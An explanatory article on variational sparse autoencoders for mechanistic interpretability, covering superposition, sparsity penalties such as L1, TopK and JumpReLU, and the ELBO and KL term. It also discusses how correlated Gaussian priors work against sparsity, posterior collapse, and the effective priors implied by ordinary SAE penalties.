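# Variational sparse autoencoders: how the choice of prior shapes the features found in neural activations

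## What are sparse and variational autoencoders, and what is the prior?

A variational sparse autoencoder (V-SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It combines a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a variational autoencoder (VAE). An SAE rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A VAE describes each state by a probability distribution and pulls it towards the prior, a distribution that the researcher chose beforehand. The combination interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, but they don't yet know whether a well-chosen prior helps an autoencoder find the parts that the larger network uses.

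### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for that token, called the activation and written x. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer model whose activation has 512 numbers, one per neuron.

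A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many neurons respond to more than one feature, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions w, each scaled by the strength z of its feature:

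x ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons. However, reading one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present, which is called interference. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features rarely occur together and there is little interference.

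Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy network that had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

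It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with its toy model, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list superposition among the field's hypotheses in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network could store its features along perfectly perpendicular directions and still have polysemantic neurons, because those directions do not line up with the neurons. Either explanation of polysemantic neurons gives a reason to look for directions instead of neurons, and superposition also gives a reason to look for more directions than there are neurons.

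### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE carries out that search. Its encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and its decoder turns z back into a reconstruction x̂. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wz + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices E and W and the offsets b and c. Each coordinate of z is a latent. The matrix W is the dictionary: each of its columns is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Ideally each latent tracks one feature of the network. The code is usually much longer than the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

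Good reconstruction cannot pin down such a code by itself. With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes produce exactly the same x̂. Researchers therefore add a demand for sparsity, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the resulting loss in a general form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and the coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction quality to give up for sparsity.

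The oldest choice for S(z) is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. It produces exact zeros, but it also makes the latents that should be active too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains one feature of strength a, along a direction of length 1, and the dictionary already has the right column for it. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the minimum lies at z = a − λ/2. The latent is too small by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. The L1 penalty can also be reduced by rescaling alone, since halving every latent and doubling every dictionary column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1.

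TopK drops the L1 penalty. It keeps the K largest latents, sets the others to zero, and leaves reconstruction error as the main loss. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructs activations better than ReLU with L1 at the same number of active latents. But every token gets the same K, however simple or complicated its content. Large SAEs also tend to accumulate dead latents, which never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, while their largest SAE, trained with countermeasures, had 7%.

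Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so there is no shrinkage. The penalty counts the active latents. A count is hard to train on because a small change to a threshold leaves the loss on almost any single token unchanged, so the method estimates how the average loss over many tokens would change. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity.

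The sparsity rule affects which features an SAE finds. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cite a synthetic test with 128 known features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. Although the data were artificial, the result shows that feature recovery can depend heavily on the assumed number of active latents. All these rules concern how many latents are active, or how strongly, but none has a term for *which* latents occur together. They therefore treat a code that pairs "French text" with "mentions Paris" the same as one that pairs "French text" with "HTTP request" if the latents have the same strengths, although the first pair is surely more common.

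### Variational autoencoders

A VAE can express that kind of knowledge in its prior. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) presents the VAE as a latent-variable model, which describes how unobserved quantities could have generated the data. The model first draws a code z from a distribution p(z), called the prior, and then draws the data point x from a distribution p(x|z), called the likelihood, which the decoder supplies. The prior therefore sets how probable each combination of latents is before x is observed.

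Fitting the model means making the observed data probable. The probability of x under the whole model, its evidence, averages over every code that could have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

For a flexible decoder nobody can compute this integral, nor the true posterior p(z|x), the distribution over codes once x is known. Kingma and Welling's way round is to train an encoder that outputs an approximate posterior q(z|x). Where the encoder of an SAE gives one code, this encoder gives a distribution over codes. For any choice of q,

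log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and otherwise positive. The ELBO can therefore never exceed log p(x), which explains its name, the evidence lower bound. Raising it either makes the data more probable under the model or brings the encoder's posterior closer to the true one. Unlike the evidence, it consists of pieces that a computer can evaluate or estimate:

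ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). In words: draw codes from the encoder's distribution, score how well they account for the activation, and subtract a charge for the distance between that distribution and the prior. If the likelihood is Gaussian with a fixed spread, its logarithm is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to a scale and a constant. So the ELBO, with its sign reversed, has the same shape as the SAE loss: reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code. The difference is that the penalty now follows from a distribution.

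One technical obstacle remains. Training adjusts the encoder by following gradients, and a random draw stands between the encoder and the loss. The obvious way to estimate the gradient is too noisy to be practical. Kingma and Welling instead write the draw as

z = μ + σε

where the encoder outputs the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each latent, and ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, a noise value of −1 gives z = 1.5. All the randomness now sits in ε, which does not depend on the encoder, and gradients pass through μ and σ as they would through any ordinary calculation. This is the reparameterisation trick. In their experiments a single draw per data point was enough, given batches of 100.

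Kingma and Welling's worked example uses the prior N(0, I), a Gaussian in which every latent has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two latents are correlated. The ELBO does not require this prior, and the prior does not make a VAE sparse in the sense that an SAE is. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) describes how latents that the reconstruction does not need fill with random noise, which the decoder filters out, so they carry no information but are not zero.

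### Joining the two

In June 2025 researchers proposed the V-SAE by writing the SAE itself as a latent-variable model. It has three ingredients:

- a prior over codes, p(z) = N(0, Σ)
- a decoder, p(x|z) = N(Wz, s²I), where W is the dictionary and s² a fixed noise level
- an encoder, q(z|x) = N(μ(x), diag(σ²(x))), which gives each latent its own mean and variance for each activation

Training minimises

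E‖x − Wz‖² + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

with the coefficient β setting how hard the prior pulls. The covariance matrix Σ is the new element. Its diagonal holds the variance of each latent, and its other entries record which latents tend to rise and fall together.

The proposal was meant to get rid of ad hoc penalties. L1 and TopK yield usable codes, but neither derives from an account of how features occur together in a network. If features come in families or tend to accompany one another, a researcher could encode that in Σ, and the autoencoder might then isolate features that an ordinary SAE splits or merges. The first trials used only small synthetic data sets.

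In the later *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) sample z as a VAE does, apply TopK to the sample, and use the prior N(0, I). Their model therefore uses the prior alongside the sparsity rule it was meant to replace. Because the noise enters before TopK, it can change which latents are selected for a given activation, whereas a plain TopK SAE always selects the same ones.

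The prior doesn't have to be Gaussian either. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) model each latent as a binary variable that is on with some probability. They also drop the encoder and find the posterior for each activation by repeatedly correcting an estimate. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, their largest model matched reference SAEs at detecting concepts after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for the reference SAEs. This is an impressive result for the probabilistic view of SAEs, but it is hardly evidence for structured priors, because the model treats the latents as independent of one another. Vafaii and colleagues attribute the gain to better inference and better dictionary learning.

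A prior is a form of inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning method that makes it favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Every SAE needs such a bias because many codes reconstruct the same activation. The L1 penalty favours codes whose values add up to a small total. A prior with correlations favours particular combinations of latents, and it can help only if the network's features combine in that way.

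### Three things called "latent geometry"

The phrase "matching the prior to the geometry of the features" is ambiguous, because "geometry" can refer to the code, the dictionary or the activations. To see the difference, suppose the activations have two dimensions and there are two latents, one for "French text" and one for "mentions Paris". For simplicity, both latents are Gaussian with variance 1.

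*Code geometry* is the distribution of z: whether the two latents rise and fall together. *Dictionary geometry* is the angle between the two columns of W. *Activation geometry* is the shape of the cloud of points x. The three are linked, since without noise the covariance of the activations equals WΣWᵀ, but they are not the same, as two different arrangements show:

| | Correlation between the latents | Dictionary columns | Resulting activations |
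|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 0.8 | (1, 0) and (0, 1), 90° apart | variances 1, covariance 0.8 |
| Arrangement B | 0 | (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), about 37° apart | variances 1, covariance 0.8 |

The cloud of activations is the same ellipse in both rows. In A, it is elongated because French text and Paris tend to occur together. In B, they occur independently, and the ellipse is elongated because their directions overlap. We could not distinguish A from B with any amount of Gaussian data of this kind, but the prior can favor one of them. A prior with a correlation of 0.8 fits only A, and an uncorrelated prior fits only B.

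The prior does this by acting on the code. It enters the loss only through the KL term, which contains the distribution of z but not the dictionary W. It affects the dictionary indirectly, because when some codes incur a higher KL penalty, training moves the columns of W so that codes with a lower penalty can still reconstruct the activations. The prior does not affect the activations, because they come from a network that has already been trained.

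This makes it difficult to put knowledge about features into a prior, because that knowledge often concerns angles. Shi and colleagues use "feature geometry" for the matrix of inner products between feature directions, which is a property of the dictionary. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models place related features at meaningful angles rather than keeping them all nearly perpendicular. But a small angle between two directions does not imply that their latents are active together. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close in meaning, and their directions may well be close too, yet a single token rarely stands for both, so the correlation between their latents would be zero or slightly negative. If a researcher copied the angle between their directions into Σ, the prior would wrongly treat the two latents as likely to be active together.

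## How does the prior enter the loss, and what does it push on?

The prior enters the loss through the KL term, which has an exact formula when the prior and the encoder's posterior are both Gaussian. We can use this formula to work out which codes the term penalizes least and most.

### The KL term for Gaussian codes

The formula is easiest to write with the precision matrix Λ, the inverse of the prior's covariance matrix Σ. Suppose the code has k latents, the prior has mean zero, and the posterior has mean μ and covariance S. Then, as Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, write it,

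KL = ½ [trace(ΛS) + μᵀΛμ − log det(ΛS) − k]

Only μᵀΛμ contains the mean. It is zero at μ = 0 and grows with the square of the mean, at a rate that depends on which latents are active together. The trace grows with the noise and so pushes the noise down, while −log det(ΛS) grows without limit as the noise shrinks and so pushes the noise up. Subtracting k makes the total zero when the posterior equals the prior.

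With the isotropic prior N(0, I), Λ is the identity matrix and each latent has its own separate cost:

½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The KL penalty pulls the mean towards 0 with a force of μ. It also pulls on the noise scale σ with a force of 1/σ − σ, which raises σ when it is below 1 and lowers it when it is above 1 (Demisse, 2026, *λ-VAE*). The penalty is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1.

The noise part of the penalty is poorly suited to sparse codes. An SAE latent is off for most tokens, and a latent that is reliably off has a mean of 0 and almost no noise. A Gaussian prior penalizes such low noise. At σ = 0.1, each latent that is off adds 1.8 nats to the penalty (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Baker and Li's V-SAE has 2,048 latents and a minimum σ of about 0.05. At that minimum, the penalty for a code with every mean at zero would be about 5,100 nats per token.

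Public V-SAE code avoids this by fixing σ at 1 and not sampling. Baker and Li show that the KL term then reduces to ½‖μ‖², a penalty on the squared size of the code. For any other Gaussian prior with precision matrix Λ, fixing the noise reduces the KL term to ½μᵀΛμ plus a constant. If Λ comes from a graph of related latents, this term penalizes differences between neighbors. Li, Panteleev and colleagues obtain the same expression by letting the noise go to zero, but the logarithm in the KL term then goes to infinity, so treating the noise as fixed is safer.

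### Two latents with correlation 0.8

Take the latents for "French text" and "mentions Paris" again, each with variance 1 under the prior. If the prior gives them a correlation of 0.8, inverting Σ gives a precision matrix with 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off it. The cost of the mean is then

½μᵀΛμ = (μ₁² − 1.6μ₁μ₂ + μ₂²) / 0.72

compared with (μ₁² + μ₂²) / 2 under the isotropic prior. For three codes this comes to:

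| Mean of the code (French, Paris) | Isotropic prior | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): both on | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| (1, −1): opposite signs | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| (1, 0): French alone | 0.50 | 1.39 |

As intended, the correlated prior lowers the penalty on the first code, where French text and Paris are active together. Its heavy penalty on opposite signs matters less, because an SAE with ReLU has no negative latents. The last row matters most, because a latent in a sparse code usually fires without most of its related latents, and the correlated prior penalizes this almost three times as much as the isotropic prior does.

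Turning on the Paris latent at full strength would reduce the penalty from 1.39 to 0.56. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the latent's value is 0.8. So when the model processes a French sentence that has nothing to do with Paris, the KL term pushes the Paris latent up, and only the reconstruction error keeps it down. A correlated Gaussian prior therefore works against sparsity.

The effect grows with group size. If ten latents all have pairwise correlations of 0.8, the penalty is 2.26 when one fires alone at strength 1, but only 0.61 in total when all ten fire together, each at strength 1.

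A Gaussian correlation relates the amounts of two latents. If one is at 1, for example, the other should be near 0.8. The relationship is also symmetric, so a single correlation cannot express what a researcher may know, for example that mentions of Paris are common in French text although most French text never mentions Paris.

### Information and mismatch

The formula gives the KL for one activation, but training minimises its average over all of them. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, split that average into two meaningful parts. They use the aggregate posterior q(z), which is the distribution of codes pooled over the whole data set. For any code,

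log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)]

and averaging both sides over activations and their codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z), the mutual information between activation and code, measures how much the code reveals about which activation produced it. KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) measures the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior. Only the KL term contains the prior, so with the encoder and decoder held fixed, the best prior is the one that best fits the pooled codes, as *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) points out.

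Reducing the information in the code harms reconstruction. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains this by the overlap between posteriors. The KL falls when posteriors become wider or their means move closer together, but then a code drawn for one activation could also have come from another, and the code no longer determines which one to reconstruct. The resulting error is smallest when the confused activations are similar, so this pressure tends to give similar activations nearby codes.

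A mismatch between the prior and q(z) need not harm reconstruction. Hoffman and Johnson note that setting the prior equal to q(z) would remove the mismatch without changing the encoder or decoder, although this is impractical for large data sets and risks overfitting. When the prior is fixed, the encoder has to move the codes to reduce the mismatch. This reduces reconstruction quality unless the decoder can undo the move, and the linear decoder of a V-SAE can undo little more than stretching and rotation.

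Hoffman and Johnson (2016) measured both parts in VAEs trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With 2 latents, the average KL consisted of 7.20 nats of information and 0.21 of mismatch. With 20 latents, the figures were 10.67 and 9.53. The information was already close to its maximum of about 11 nats, enough to identify each training image, and almost half of the KL came from mismatch. Hoffman and Johnson explain on their poster that the mismatch grows partly because many narrow posteriors have to fill the space the prior covers, which is harder in more dimensions. A V-SAE has thousands of latents, most of them off at any time, so its mismatch with a Gaussian prior is probably much worse.

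A correlated prior can reduce the mismatch, but it adds mismatch if the correlation it assumes isn't there. Suppose the pooled codes for French and Paris are Gaussian with variance 1. If their true correlation is 0.8, the isotropic prior leaves a mismatch of 0.51 nats and the correlated prior leaves none. If they are independent, the isotropic prior fits perfectly and the correlated prior leaves 1.27 nats, about two and a half times the mismatch from missing a real correlation.

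### Beta and the reconstruction trade-off

The coefficient β multiplies information and mismatch alike. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call the average KL the rate R and the average of −log p(x|z) the distortion D. Minimising D + βR finds the point at which one more nat of rate would reduce the distortion by exactly β nats. In the form used by *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026), adapted to an autoencoder,

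D + βR = H + (β − 1) I(x; z) + decoder gap + β × mismatch

where H is the entropy of the data, which training can't change, and the decoder gap measures how far the decoder falls short of the best possible use of the code. If the gap and the mismatch were both zero, the loss would reward information when β is below 1, penalise it when β is above 1, and be indifferent at 1.

Alemi and colleagues came close to this situation on MNIST, with a decoder so powerful that it could generate plausible digits without any code:

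| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | nearly identical to the input |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | keep the style of each digit |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | keep the digit and stroke width, but not the details |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | unrelated to the input: an 8 came back as a 3 |

The last two models have almost the same ELBO, −80.3 and −80.6, although one code carries information and the other carries practically none. A good ELBO therefore doesn't prove that the code is useful. A V-SAE's linear decoder, by contrast, needs the code to reconstruct activations, so the improvement in reconstruction from an informative code can outweigh the KL penalty even when β exceeds 1.

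The appropriate value of β also depends on the scale of the activations. The V-SAE loss uses the raw squared error, whereas the Gaussian log-likelihood divides that error by 2s², where s² is the decoder's noise variance. The V-SAE loss therefore matches the ELBO only when β = 2s². Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Don't Blame the ELBO!* that changing β is equivalent to changing the decoder noise. If a researcher doubles every activation, the squared error quadruples, and β must quadruple to keep the same trade-off. Values of β from different experiments are comparable only if the activations have the same scale.

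For a single latent, β acts through the noise. Baker and Li give an upper limit on what a latent can carry:

information ≤ ½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats

Here Var(μ) is the variance of the latent's mean across tokens. The formula comes from the theory of noisy channels, with μ as the signal. If Var(μ) is 0.75 and σ² is 0.25, the limit is 0.69 nats, or one bit. Demisse notes that when the pooled codes match the prior, Var(μ) equals 1 − σ² and the limit simplifies to −log σ. A higher β raises σ, so the latent can transmit fewer distinctions.

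A sparse latent carries much less information than this. If it is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest, it can carry at most 0.056 nats, however little noise it has. But under the isotropic prior, keeping its noise down to σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.32 nats on every token. Most of that penalty comes from the mismatch between the sparse latent and the prior, under which a latent would vary all the time.

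When an autoencoder can transmit only limited information, it keeps whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. Burgess and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that received the true position, scale, shape and rotation of simple white shapes, added noise to each value, and reconstructed the images. They gradually raised the permitted KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only position, since a misplaced shape gets many pixels wrong. Scale followed at around 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 and the right rotation by 23.8. By the same logic, a high β in a V-SAE would first remove features that contribute little to the size of the activation, even though some of them could have a large effect on what the language model does next.

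Poor reconstruction may come mainly from the sampling noise rather than the KL term. On a one-layer language model, Baker and Li's TopK SAE explained 90.0% of the variance in the activations. Their V-SAE with sampling explained 32.9% at β = 0.0001 and none by β = 0.01. Removing the KL term entirely still gave only 35.1%, while turning off sampling and keeping β at 1 gave 88.9%. Most of the drop came from adding noise before TopK, so tuning β could not fix it.

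### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, a latent's posterior is the same as the prior for practically every input, so the latent carries no information. Demisse's force on the noise shows how this happens. The reconstruction error normally pushes σ down, because noise in a useful latent spoils the output. If the decoder doesn't use the latent, that push disappears. The KL term then moves the mean to 0 and σ to 1, and the latent becomes pure noise drawn from the prior.

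Lucas and colleagues show that a linear VAE with an isotropic prior does not represent directions in which the data vary less than the decoder noise, and *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) extends the rule to other values of β. In the V-SAE loss, without ReLU or TopK, the threshold is a variance of β/2, which is 1 when β = 2. If the activations then have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another, one latent represents the stronger direction at the optimum, with noise σ² = 0.25. It carries 0.69 nats and reduces the squared error along that direction from 4 to 1. The latent for the weaker direction collapses and its dictionary column shrinks to zero, because representing that direction would increase the weighted KL term by more than it would reduce the squared error.

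Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that a similar rule applies to nonlinear VAEs, with every latent collapsing once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. In their test on synthetic data whose largest variance was 1, the KL fell to zero at a noise variance of 1, as predicted.

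Lucas and colleagues also tested deep VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL stayed below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. With the decoder's noise variance fixed at 10, 90% of the latents collapsed, compared with 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. When the model learned the noise variance, the variance settled between 1.18 and 1.32 from every starting value, but the share of collapsed latents still ranged from 23% to 74%, so the outcome depends partly on the course of training. The model with the best ELBO had 48% of its latents collapsed, so collapse isn't always a fault.

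Researchers disagree about how much the KL term contributes to latent collapse. Lucas and colleagues prove that in a linear VAE it adds no bad local optima to those of the likelihood, so collapse there comes from the probability model, especially from a badly chosen noise level. Demisse puts more weight on training dynamics in deep models, where the decoder's push against noise can fade faster than the KL term's pull towards it. Reducing the noise that reaches the decoder, while still computing the KL from the original σ, cut collapsed latents from 16 to 1 on a black-and-white version of MNIST. The linear result is more relevant to V-SAEs because their decoders are linear.

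An isotropic Gaussian prior with a linear decoder also rules out superposition. At the optimum that Lucas and colleagues describe, all the nonzero dictionary columns are perpendicular. Activations with 512 dimensions allow at most 512 such columns, so at least 1,536 of 2,048 latents would collapse however small β was. A V-SAE therefore has to rely on ReLU, TopK or a different prior to use a dictionary with more columns than the activations have dimensions.

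Unlike the dead latents of an ordinary SAE, collapsed latents keep producing random values. The decoder of an ordinary VAE filters out these values by giving collapsed latents a weight of zero, but *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* points out that a zero weight blocks a latent for every input. A VAE therefore tends to use the same latents for all inputs, while an SAE can use different latents for different tokens.

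A V-SAE whose dictionary columns all have length 1 can't set a column to zero, so TopK has to filter out the noise, but does so imperfectly. In one of Baker and Li's trained models, 24% of the latents that TopK selected had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

With a correlated prior, a latent that the decoder doesn't use can become a noisy copy of another latent instead of pure noise. Suppose the decoder doesn't use the Paris latent, and the French latent is active with mean μ₁. The KL is then lowest when the Paris latent has a mean of 0.8μ₁ and a noise variance of 0.36. A researcher who looked only at the codes would see two correlated latents and might conclude that the autoencoder had found two related features.

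## Does an ordinary sparse autoencoder already assume a prior?

The sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE acts as a prior, even though the loss has no KL term and researchers do not write down a prior. We can calculate which distribution each common penalty corresponds to.

### The most probable code

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given an activation is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. If the decoder is Gaussian, N(Wz, s²I), as in a V-SAE, taking the negative logarithm gives

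−log p(z|x) = ‖x − Wz‖² / 2s² − log p(z) + constant

Multiplying the right-hand side by 2s² gives the squared error minus 2s² log p(z). This is the SAE loss if λS(z) equals −2s² log p(z), up to a constant. The code with the lowest loss is then the most probable code for that activation, or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The L1 penalty corresponds to an independent Laplace prior on each latent:

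p(zᵢ) = exp(−|zᵢ|/τ) / 2τ

This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and τ sets its width. Its negative logarithm, summed over the code, is the code's L1 norm divided by τ, plus a constant, so λ = 2s²/τ. ReLU latents use only the right half of the distribution.

The Laplace prior also gives a reason for the L1 penalty to shrink latents by λ/2, which equals s²/τ. With s² = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, a feature of strength 1 gets a latent of 0.8. Small strengths are more probable than large ones under the prior, so in the most probable explanation of the activation, some of the feature's apparent strength is noise.

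Priors differ in how they treat activity that is spread over several latents. The two codes below have the same length, but one of them divides its activity between two latents:

| Prior on each latent | Penalty | Code (1, 1) | Code (1.41, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | half the square of z | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Laplace | absolute value of z | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Cauchy | log(1 + z²) | 1.39 | 1.10 |

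The Gaussian prior gives both codes the same penalty, while the other two favor the sparser code. When several codes reconstruct an activation equally well, the prior determines which one is selected. Suppose the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (1, 1). Both (0, 0, 1.41) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) reconstruct it. The Laplace prior selects the code with one active latent, and the Gaussian prior selects the code with three. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, made the same comparison on a 64-sample segment of speech, using 128 dictionary elements. Representing the segment took far more large coefficients under the Gaussian prior than under the Laplace prior.

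This way of reading a penalty comes from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (June 1996), Olshausen and Field minimized squared error plus a sparsity cost on small patches of natural scenes. They noted in a figure caption that the cost can be interpreted as the negative logarithm of a prior with independent coefficients. Most of the 192 image elements their model learned were localized and oriented, like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. They tried three sparsity costs, including the L1 and Cauchy penalties above, and got similar results.

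Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, worked this out in full and credited the observation to Harpur and Prager. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then focused on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. Sparsity makes such a code a nonlinear function of the image, because each image activates only the elements needed to represent it.

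Olshausen and Field searched for the best code separately for each image. An SAE's encoder instead computes each code in one step, with the same weights for all activations, so it may miss the most probable code. Training an SAE therefore approximates a MAP search.

### What the most probable code leaves out

The MAP estimate keeps only the peak of the posterior over codes and discards its width. If two different codes explain an activation almost equally well, the estimate returns only one of them and does not show that the other exists.

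Olshausen starts from the evidence p(x), the same integral over codes that a VAE has to approximate, and replaces the integral with the largest value of p(x|z)p(z) over z. This is reasonable if the decoder noise is small and that product has a single smooth peak. In terms of the ELBO, it means using a posterior q(z|x) of zero width.

Ignoring the width also removes a natural limit on the dictionary. If latent i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the latents vary independently, the expected squared error is

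E‖x − Wz‖² = ‖x − Wμ‖² + Σ σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is the dictionary column for latent i. Longer columns amplify the noise and so increase the error. At zero width the last term vanishes, so nothing in the loss stops the columns from growing. Olshausen calls the usual remedy, fixing their lengths, "rather ad hoc".

The full evidence would settle the scale without that step. Take a single latent with x = wz, no noise, w positive and a Laplace prior on z. Then

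−log p(x) = |x|/(wτ) + log w + constant

The MAP loss contains only the first term, which falls towards zero as w grows. The log w term appears because a larger w spreads the same total probability over a wider range of x. With both terms, the best w is the average of |x| divided by τ. If |x| averages 2 and τ is 1, the best w is 2.

How much the width matters in practice is less clear. In a preliminary test, Olshausen gave each coefficient a Gaussian posterior with an adjustable width and found no significant difference in the results, but he still fixed the column lengths. Lewicki and Sejnowski kept the peak and added a correction for the width of the posterior around it. They report that the uncorrected method tends to break down when noise is low or when there are many more latents than dimensions, as in many SAEs.

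The prior in this account describes the loss, and the codes produced by training may look quite different. For example, a sample from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero, but the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior often is. Olshausen and Millman found a similar mismatch in *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior* after imposing a Cauchy prior on an image model. The coefficients tended to be either nearly zero or clearly active, which a Cauchy distribution does not describe well. Olshausen and Millman replaced the Cauchy prior with a mixture of Gaussians and learned its parameters from the data, an early step towards models that keep a whole distribution over sparse codes.

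### The effective priors of TopK and JumpReLU

TopK has no penalty to convert into a prior, but *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives an effective prior from TopK's constraint. Under this prior, every set of K latents is equally likely to be active, and each active latent's strength is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum. For JumpReLU, the number of active latents can vary, and each extra one lowers the probability density by the same factor. Both priors are flat over the strengths of the active latents, which fits the absence of shrinkage.

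Neither prior relates particular latents to one another. Suppose a TopK SAE has 1,000 latents and K = 10. Under the prior, each latent is active 1% of the time. If the "French text" latent is active, every other latent's probability of being active drops to 0.9%, because only nine of the remaining 999 can be active.

The MAP account fits TopK less well than it fits L1. To find the most probable code under the TopK prior, an encoder would have to compare every possible set of K latents, which a TopK encoder does not do.

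### Independence across tokens

The main argument of Lubana and colleagues concerns the order of tokens in a text. An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, and each token's penalty depends only on its own code. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities, so for a text with T tokens

p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_T)

where z₁ is now the whole code for the first token, and p is the same distribution at every position. Under this prior, the codes of different tokens are independent, and the number of active latents has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. Lubana and colleagues prove this for ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each token. The same argument applies to a V-SAE. However many correlations Σ contains, they relate latents within one token and not across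 tokens.

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each position, they took activations from many texts, scaled them to length 1 and averaged the squared cosine between pairs. The inverse of this average is an effective number of dimensions. If the activations spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the average is 0.01 and the inverse is 100. The effective number of dimensions rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

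They conclude that later tokens need more latents. But their measure pools many texts, so it would also rise if the texts became more different from one another while the number of features in each activation stayed the same.

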